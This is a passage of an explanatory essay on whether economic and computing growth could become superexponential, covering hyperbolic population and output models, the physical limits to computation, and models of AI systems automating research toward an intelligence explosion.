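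The loop broke at the link from food to people. As incomes rose further, parents in one country after another chose to have fewer children. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, and the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Kremer's full model includes this change: population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

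If the population P stops growing, technology grows exponentially under dT/dt = gPT, so r falls from 2 to 1. If ideas also get harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, explains that in the most plausible models even exponential growth requires a growing population. Growth can be superexponential if extra output also produces extra people. That would explain why growth has not sped up since about 1880 in the leading economies, where higher incomes no longer led to larger families.

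Von Foerster and colleagues expected population growth to keep accelerating unless society deliberately stopped it. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Some governments restricted births, China's most severely, but births also fell in countries without such policies.

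There were signs of this change before 1960. Birth rates in France had been falling since around 1800, and most of Europe had followed by the early twentieth century. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals to reduce the influence of migration and local fluctuations. This was reasonable for fitting a long-run curve, but it hid that rising incomes had already stopped bringing faster population growth in the richest countries.

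### The same idea applied to world output

World output has slowed less than population, and it may be a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. Several researchers have therefore looked for a singularity in economic data instead. Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted singular curves to both population and output and found a singularity in each at about 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked in about 1970 and interpreted the peak as the start of the transition to a new regime. This makes their forecast hard to test, because either a slowdown or continued acceleration before 2052 would count in its favour.

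Roodman built chance into the equation. In his model, a war, plague or boom changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so a plague can delay all later growth. Ordinary curve-fitting treats these shocks as errors around a smooth path. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when about four million people lived near subsistence, to 2019. The growth rate rose roughly with the 0.55 power of output, which corresponds to an r of about 1.55.

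He then simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and they varied enormously. In a smaller set of 20 runs, one economy exploded before 3000 BC and others had still not exploded by AD 5000. When he started from actual output in 2019, however, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that the economy would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹ if the equation is correct, which is the main doubt.

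Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to data before each date and checking where the next figure fell among its simulations. World output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Growth therefore sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and has recently been slower and steadier.

The recent gap resembles the one in population. A smooth curve through Roodman's data matches the level of output in 2019 fairly well, but it implies growth of more than 6% a year at that point and about 8.5% in 2026. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year, and has since grown at roughly 3%. The current trend therefore does not support the 2047 date, although a pause would not rule out a later acceleration, and Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

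To explore why output might behave this way, Roodman also modelled an economy that invests in technology just as it invests in factories and skills. Standard economic models instead assume that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, which keeps growth steady. In his example, labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 unit, and so does output. Each generation, every factor grows by an amount equal to output. The factors rise to 2, then 6, and a further round would take them to 42. Because better technology multiplies what the other factors produce, output rises from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. Growth accelerates, with output multiplying by 4, then 9, then 49.

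Output in the example stays finite because the steps have a fixed length. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run path of the economy is unstable and a wide range of futures is possible.

Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explained the same acceleration without a hyperbola. He fitted three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 909 years under farming. In his model, it doubles every 6.3 years under industry, although the world economy has not yet fully reached that pace. Each new period's growth was between 100 and 250 times as fast as the last. Another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to one or two weeks, and Hanson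 thought such a jump might well come within a century.

Two past jumps are very little evidence about a third. Hanson's model also doesn't explain what starts a new growth mode, so its timing is a guess based on how much the economy grew in earlier modes. Roodman, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, adds that a series of such jumps would itself converge on a singularity. The mode after the next could arrive within days and have a doubling time of seconds.

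### Whether the ancient data can support a hyperbola

All these curves depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argues that the estimates are too poor to show a hyperbola. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even for AD 1, modern estimates range from about 170 million to more than 300 million people, while von Foerster's curve gives about 95 million.

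Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. He doubts that this continued a trend thousands of years old, since a single transition from farming to industry would fit the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a power law to the population data up to 1700, r was between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 2. He gives this result little weight because the data are so bad. He also found weak evidence against a steady hyperbola in counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to past population, but he was unsure how reliable those counts were.

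He also argues from history. Foragers could not accumulate much capital because they moved around. Farming societies could, but they depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy and did almost no organised research. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and laboratories. One equation with fixed constants is unlikely to describe all three kinds of society.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are mostly unreliable, but he thought that removing them would do little to change the choice between the two theories. He argued that three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve and are a poor fit for the better-documented growth since 1500. He also argued that the idea of distinct revolutions depends on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures. Garfinkel answered that a transition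 lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, gave population a single large boost in that period.

Christiano calculates that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth. Four million people would have become more than 50 billion, so growth must have been slower before AD 1. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate over 10,000 years would have meant about 100-fold growth, which is plausible. A higher population estimate for AD 1 could therefore remove the evidence that growth accelerated before modern times.

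Roodman objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether r equals 2, when any value above 1 leads to a singularity. But he agreed that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, as his own tests suggested. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later contribution to the debate, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair for the record as a whole. Growth did accelerate over ten thousand years, but it is unknown whether it did so smoothly, and the dates of 2026, 2047 and 2052 all depend on smooth acceleration.

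### From people to computers

Records of computing are much better than those of ancient population, and they cover more doublings. Von Foerster's curve describes about five doublings of population between AD 1 and 1960, while the price-performance of computing has doubled more than 40 times since 1850. But better data would not have made the population forecast correct, because it failed when people's behaviour changed. Similarly, smaller transistors stopped allowing faster clocks in the mid-2000s. Neither curve could have predicted the change, because neither represented the relationship that changed.

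The link between income and population growth broke, but this may not happen with machines. A society can't turn extra income directly into more adults, because parents decide how many children to have and each child takes about two decades to grow up. Manufacturers, however, can build computers as fast as money, factories, materials and electricity allow. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says growth accelerated in the past because labour, capital and technology could all accumulate, until falling fertility ended this for labour. The writer Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the link by turning money into researchers. Kendiukhov uses the same equation as Kremer's simple model, with machine intelligence in place of population.

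This works only if computers can do the research themselves. If some part of it still needs human researchers, their number limits the speed of the loop. The supply of machines also has limits that the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory or a power station.

Population growth slowed because richer parents stopped using their extra income to raise larger families. Owners of computers could likewise decide to spend less of their gains on building more computers, and governments could restrict how many these owners build.

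## How much room is left before growth must stop

Money, electricity and factories already limit how many computers people can build. Present chip technology could probably become a few hundred times more efficient. The physical limits on any possible machine are more than a hundred doublings away. Some of these limits put a maximum on capacity, while others only slow its growth.

### Money, power, factories and memory

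Spending on computers can grow faster than the economy only for a while. If it started at 1% of the world's output and doubled every year while output grew by 3% a year, it would exceed all output in less than seven years. Its growth must therefore slow to roughly that of the economy well before then, though computational capacity can still grow faster than spending if the machines keep improving. In 2022 the researchers Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated the growth in computation for training the largest AI models and found that its cost would soon exceed the gross domestic product of the United States. The pace of 2012 to 2020 could therefore hardly last beyond 2026, and no training run today costs anything close to the country's GDP.

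Electricity limits how many chips can run at once. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, draws 700 watts. A site with a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run 1.4 million of them if none of that power went to cooling or networking. Once the chips use all the power the grid connection can supply, the owner can add computation only by getting more operations from each joule or obtaining more power. New power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a shortage delays growth but doesn't permanently cap it.

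If advanced chip factories made the same number of chips every year and each chip lasted five years, the number in use would grow in a straight line for five years and then level off. Growth would resume when new factories opened.

Shortages of money, power and factories limit the total amount of computing, but a shortage of memory also limits what each chip can do. However fast its arithmetic, a processor has to wait when data arrive too slowly. The philosopher Magnus Vinding cites estimates that memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which data move) grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2 every two years. In the same comparison, the computation used to train large language models grew about 750-fold every two years. Most of that increase came from using more chips, each of which brings its own memory, so the shortage per chip is much smaller than these figures suggest. Designers can also place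 more memory next to the processor. Memory therefore slows local growth, but nothing suggests that it has reached a final ceiling.

### The limit of present chips

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a technology that builds circuits from complementary pairs of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. They looked for the smallest amount of energy that one arithmetic operation would need, which they split between switching transistors and charging the wires that connect them:

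E = QN + CLNV²

Q is the heat from one transistor as it switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, with one wire per transistor. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L is the length of each wire and V is the voltage.

The simplest useful circuit, which multiplies two 4-bit numbers, needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of them switch at a time, so N could be as low as 30. Real chips need many more transistors to direct the work and store data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, although many serve other purposes. Ho and colleagues set the upper end of the range for N at 3,000.

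The wires may be harder to improve. Their capacitance per metre has stayed about the same since 2007, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. The energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce the energy 49-fold. Below that, transistors become hard to turn fully on or off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel any further savings.

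Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the range for each quantity and repeated the calculation many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so a final gain of 40-fold or 1,000-fold would not be surprising.

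A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, CMOS would reach its ceiling 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. A fivefold error in the ceiling would move the date by only about six years.

This ceiling also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues use a 2023 price of 30,000 dollars for an H100 and about 3,000 dollars for five years of electricity. Even if the chip were free, computation would be only 11 times cheaper. With the full efficiency gain as well, it would be about 2,200 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings of price-performance. Further gains would require cheaper electricity or a different technology.

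The estimate leaves out other possible technologies, including optical and analog computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover their energy. Limits have also shifted within CMOS. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap predicted that current leaking through idle transistors would soon account for most of a processor's power use. Engineers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a raised, fin-shaped channel that leaks far less. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, 80 billion older transistors would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts.

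### Landauer's bound and reversible computing

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. So if a circuit resets a bit to 0 whatever its earlier value, the information about that value has to go somewhere, usually into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

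An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. The room for improvement depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. If it had to erase 1,000, efficiency could rise 240,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, ten more than CMOS seems to allow. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum in proportion to the temperature, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

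John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must require this much energy. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information need it. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the output reveals the input. AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

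A computer can avoid this loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores all three. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run on reversible steps like this one. The machine calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs backwards, undoing the intermediate results instead of erasing them.

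A reversible circuit recovers most of the energy it uses for each step. Lloyd notes that experimental circuits of this kind produce considerably less heat than ordinary ones. But the circuit recovers the energy only if its voltages change slowly, and the machine needs extra memory for intermediate results. Reversible computing therefore allows more operations per joule but somewhat fewer per second. It also still produces some heat, because correcting an error means erasing the wrong value. Landauer's bound is a firm limit for machines that discard information at every step, but not for computing in general.

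### The most that a kilogram can do

Energy also limits speed. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed that no machine could process more than c²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second per kilogram, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Critics objected that he had based his argument on a misreading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gives the limit a sounder basis. A system with average energy E takes at least h/(4E) to change into a clearly distinguishable state, so it can perform at most 4E/h elementary operations per second. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Counting all of its mass as energy (E = mc²) gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

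Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't increase the total operations per second, because each processor then runs more slowly. For a fixed mass, Lloyd's limit also rules out a literal singularity in this rate, since infinite speed would require infinite energy.

Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone could build the machine. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 590 million kelvin, a state he compares to a small piece of the Big Bang. It could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Its error rate would have to stay below one in 10¹⁰ operations, because correcting more errors would overheat it. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's entire output, would have to flow through one litre.

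A less violent machine could store one bit on each atomic nucleus and calculate with the ordinary electromagnetic forces between particles. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, each of which could change about 10¹⁵ times per second, giving 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would be slow. At 10¹² bits per second, reading just 10²³ bits one after another would take about 3,000 years.

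Gravity may lower Lloyd's figure. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a limit a thousand times lower for parallel work and a billion times lower for sequential work. The thousandfold reduction takes away only about ten doublings.

The Bekenstein bound limits the memory of a region to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where R is the region's radius, E is its energy and ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's laptop could hold. Only a black hole reaches the bound. The bound shrinks with the radius, so squeezing the kilogram into a black hole, the end state that Smart proposes, would lower the bound to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes. Lloyd estimates that a black hole this small would evaporate after 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

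### Waiting less instead of computing faster

Relativity seems to offer a way round these limits, because a traveller who keeps accelerating ages less than one who coasts between the same start and finish. If a user accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for 20 years by their own clock, a computer that coasted to the meeting point would have about 30,000 years to run.

Borsten and Kim asked how far this trick could go. To an accelerating traveller, empty space appears warm, and with enough acceleration the traveller burns up. If the traveller can survive a temperature T, the speed-up α over a travel time τ obeys

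ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

At room temperature, the right-hand side grows by about 10¹⁴ every second, so fuel would run out long before this limit mattered. The Bekenstein bound has the same form, with the logarithm of the number of memory states in place of ln α and the computer's size in place of the travel time.

The formula keeps the speed-up finite, whereas general relativity by itself seems to allow an infinite one. A user could fall into a rotating black hole while the computer stayed outside and sent in its results. According to the equations, the user would reach an inner boundary after a finite time and by then would have received signals from the computer's whole infinite future. The user could then learn whether any given program ever halts.

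Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. The black hole evaporates unless radiation around it keeps feeding it, and given infinite time that radiation would destroy the computer. The user would also burn up at the inner boundary. Parts of the argument depend on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, and it doesn't cover a user who is purely information and travels as a beam of light. In any case, these schemes change how long the user waits without increasing the computer's operations per second.

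### Growing outward

People can also add machines instead of improving them. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 50,000 times the world's average electricity production, so production could double at most 15 or 16 times on that sunlight. Collecting the Sun's whole output would allow about 31 more doublings.

Further growth would need other stars. Ord describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic", because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of the time since departure. Doubling that volume requires a 26% larger radius, so the expansion must last 26% longer. The next doubling takes another 26 years after 100 years of expansion, and another 2,600 years after 10,000.

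The volume's annual growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since departure, so it is 3% after a century and 0.03% after 10,000 years. Even exponential growth of 1% a year outpaces the volume after 300 years. The computers inside could keep getting denser, but only up to the limit on computation per kilogram. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so growing from the Sun's resources to the whole galaxy's takes fewer than 38 doublings. At two years per doubling, exponential growth would use up the galaxy in 75 years, though light takes tens of thousands of years to cross it.

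The expansion of the universe sets the most distant limit. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman note that because this expansion is speeding up, sufficiently distant matter will always be out of reach. They imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for its energy to return, and the expansion weakens the beams to an eighth of their energy on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

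The horizon also gives off a very faint glow, which sets a minimum temperature for any computer. Dividing the energy by Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at that temperature gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is close to this limit.

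Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years. That is about 400 doublings of 18 months each, a count that seems to start from a single bit. An H100 can already perform about 3 × 10²² operations a year. Starting from there leaves about 320 doublings, or just under 500 years.

### Counting the doublings

The time left before growth reaches Lloyd's limit depends heavily on whether growth is steady or accelerating. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If it weighs one kilogram with its circuit board, Lloyd's limit is 5.4 × 10³⁵ times higher, or 119 doublings away.

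The comparison is rough because a 16-bit operation consists of many of Lloyd's elementary operations. If it counted as 1,000 of them, ten fewer doublings would remain. Counting only the gram or two of silicon in the chip, without its board, would remove about nine doublings, and using a newer chip that is four times as fast would remove two.

The following table gives the time to reach each ceiling in two cases. In the first, every doubling takes two years. In the second, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, as in the earlier example of singular growth with r = 1.2.

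| Ceiling | Capacity per | Doublings left | Years at a steady pace | Years at an accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | joule | 7.7 | 15 | 10 |
| Landauer's bound, if an operation erases 1,000 bits | joule | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Calculation with ordinary matter | kilogram | 83 | 166 | 15 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | kilogram | 119 | 237 | 15 |

At a steady pace, capacity would reach Lloyd's limit in about 240 years, close to his own estimate of 250. At the accelerating pace, it would take less than 16 years. Raising the limit from that of ordinary matter to that of the ultimate laptop adds 71 years at the steady pace and less than an hour and a half at the accelerating pace. A distant limit restricts the level that capacity can reach, but it is almost no guide to how fast capacity will grow.

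No factory could produce 36 generations of machines in an hour and a half, so a minimum generation time would slow the accelerating growth well before it came near Lloyd's limit. Growth could also end at a much lower ceiling. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that AI systems may first run out of suitable training data or reach the limits of neural networks. If nobody found a replacement for CMOS, efficiency would stop rising at the same level on both curves, after ten years on the accelerating one and fifteen on the steady one.

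### Whether slowing trends count against an explosion

Vinding argues that present trends and nearby limits both make an explosion unlikely. Clock speeds, the price of disk storage and operations per joule all improve more slowly than they once did, and the fastest supercomputer is about a tenth as fast as it would be if the 1993 to 2013 trend had continued. World economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even as computers took over more work. Some technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors already run at around 90% efficiency, and messages cross the planet at close to the speed of light.

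He adds that at current growth rates, information processing would reach its ultimate limits in less than 250 years. He thinks the period of fastest growth may already be over, because growth should slow gradually well before it reaches a ceiling. He considers each point weak evidence and relies on their combined weight.

The ultimate limits add little to his case. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. That fraction is about 2 in 10³⁶ for Lloyd's limit and only half a percent even for the CMOS ceiling. The slowdown in graphics chips described earlier, from doubling every 2.1 years to every 3.7, cut the growth rate by 43%. A logistic curve would produce that drop only if the ceiling were about 2.3 times the present level. Progress may slow earlier than the logistic curve predicts if engineers use up the easiest improvements first, but then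 the evidence comes almost entirely from the measured slowdown.

The best reply is that computational capacity could explode without better chips. If AI systems and robots could do the work of people, they could build more factories, mines and power stations, and the number of machines could grow very quickly. A factory might build a skilled robot in days. Better software could also increase what each machine produces.

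Vinding answers that expansion without efficiency gains becomes expensive. The number of industrial robots grows by about 12% a year, and he sees no reason for that rate to jump, since machines have been replacing people one task at a time for decades without speeding up the economy. His critic replies that a technology's growth before it overtakes its rivals is a poor guide to its growth afterwards. Someone who had extrapolated personal computer sales from 1975 would have missed the acceleration that followed.

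This reply weakens the inference that slower improvement in chips means slower change in the world, but it is about growth in total computation rather than local capacity. Vinding's evidence still counts against an explosion in operations per chip, per joule or per dollar. The practical limits matter most for the total. Once chips stop becoming more efficient, every doubling of computation needs twice as much electricity, and the speed of growth depends on how quickly machines can build power stations and factories.

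## Whether computers that improve computers produce an explosion

People have designed every generation of computers so far, with growing help from computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that people would probably build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make.

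His argument gives a reason to expect a series of improvements, but not how large they are or how long each one takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The series never ends, yet no machine is more than about 21% better than the first. If every machine instead spends a year designing a successor that is 10% better, growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential only if the percentage gains get larger or the time between them gets shorter.

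### Machines as computer scientists

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put numbers on the loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists that includes both people and machines. Let c be the size of this community, counting the people alone as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, compared with the start, and let R be yearly spending on machines. His two equations are

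dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

The first means that money adds machine scientists faster when computing is cheap. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that people alone would double x every four years, his estimate of the pace in 1985. When the machines do as much research as the people, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. Together the equations give

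dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. This is the growth equation with r = 2, so the community becomes infinite in finite time at any positive level of spending. If R is 1, so that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth, after a little over 21.

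Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer science community. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million forty years later. If people then spent ten million dollars a year on more of them, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He expected the equations to fail before then, but thought the community could still grow at least 100-fold.

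The hardware arrived roughly on Solomonoff's schedule, but at a higher price. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By that estimate, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips matches the speed of ten thousand brains. At the 2023 price, the chips alone cost about three billion dollars, 30 times Solomonoff's figure. But the countdown in his model starts only when machines can do the work of computer scientists, and matching the speed of a brain does not guarantee that they can.

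In Ord's simpler version of the model, AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the model reaches a singularity after four years, as in the earlier example.

In practice, machines would take over gradually. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, described this by assuming that people add knowledge at a constant rate of 1 while computers add it at a rate equal to their speed, V. He also assumed that speed rises exponentially with knowledge. The solution is

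V = 1/(e^(t∗−t) − 1)

When computers help improve computers, growth is almost exponential until late, as in Verhulst's curve, but then it explodes instead of levelling off. If speed doubles every two years at first, computers contribute 1% as much as people to this improvement about 13 years before the singularity, 10% as much seven years before, and an equal amount two years before. Kendiukhov adds that acceleration could begin before machines match people in general, because machines might be better at developing AI in particular, or might work especially well with people.

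Moravec called the exponential link between knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation. He tried weaker links. The singularity remained when speed rose as the exponential of the square root or fourth root of knowledge. It also remained when speed rose only as the square of knowledge, which would happen if each computer's power and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. The singularity disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's first model.

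All of his versions still assume that machines produce knowledge in proportion to their total computing power. The programmer Hal Finney doubted this in a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). Finney expected diminishing returns, and further losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. For example, if research output rose only with the square root of computing power, the case in which speed is the square of knowledge would produce only exponential growth.

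### Harder ideas and more researchers

Economists who study research have a parameter for each of Finney's two objections. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the speed

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research divides among more people. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it only about 1.6 times if λ = 0.7, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

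The parameter β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λA^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, which is about 1.4 at β = 0.5. Technology can grow exponentially in this model if the number of researchers does too. Jones suggested that this happened, since better technology allowed the population to grow.

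Moore's law is a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that maintaining the steady doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

These figures imply surprisingly high returns to research, even though they look bad for an explosion. If the growth rate is constant, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of improving chips. The ratio λ/β then equals the number of times chip density (A) doubled divided by the number of times research effort (L) doubled. At two years per doubling, density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio is roughly five. If the researchers were software running on these chips,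 and each doubling of density doubled their number, progress would speed up with every chip generation.

However, the calculation attributes all the progress to researchers' labour, even though spending on chip factories also rose enormously over the period. Density has also been a poor guide to the speed of a single processor since the mid-2000s.

Software offers a more direct loop because better programs can run on the chips people already own. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work one unit of computing power can do. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the amount of research labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

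dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the standard growth equation with

r = 1 + λ − β

Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had already applied the same idea to hardware. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by 15%, and the next doubling takes 13% less time.

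Both parameters could change as the number of AI researchers grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. Going from a thousand researchers to two thousand may help much more than going from a billion to two billion. If λ falls below β as the number rises, the acceleration stops. The article still describes a technological explosion as probable if AI automates research.

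By contrast, Solomonoff suspected, in an afterthought to his paper, that making a machine n times larger would make it much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their information, while human scientists have to communicate through slow speech and writing. That would put λ above 1, outside the range that Jones allowed. Nearly all the data on λ come from human research teams and can't show whether Solomonoff was right about machines.

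### Estimates for software

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which many also call r. The ratio is above 1 whenever the exponent is, but the two numbers usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. This section still uses r for the exponent.

The ratio depends partly on how fast software has improved. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training a network to recognise images at a fixed accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of five to 14 months.

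The growth of research effort is harder to measure. If it doubled every year, the language-model figures would give a ratio of 1.5, with a range from 0.9 to 2.4. If it doubled every six months, the central figure would be only 0.75. The growth rate depends on whether "effort" means the number of researchers, their combined skill, or also the computing power they use for experiments. Depending on the definition, the ratio could fall above or below the threshold for an explosion.

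Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises several ways of making such estimates, with computer chess as one of its cases. Detailed records of software research over time are rare, so researchers have to use evidence from areas that may not resemble the development of advanced AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability in these estimates is on a ratio above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The article describes the data on both research inputs and outputs as very imperfect, and calls for experiments instead.

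Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine such estimates with judgement in the most detailed forecast of a software explosion, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume AI systems that can fully automate AI research, and estimate that software would at first improve two to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. They put λ/β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate about a 60% chance that progress then keeps accelerating, at least for a while.

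At these median values, the initial jump matters more than the later acceleration. If software efficiency doubles every eight months before automation, an eightfold jump cuts the doubling time to one month. The table below shows what happens afterwards, with β set to 0.25 for illustration.

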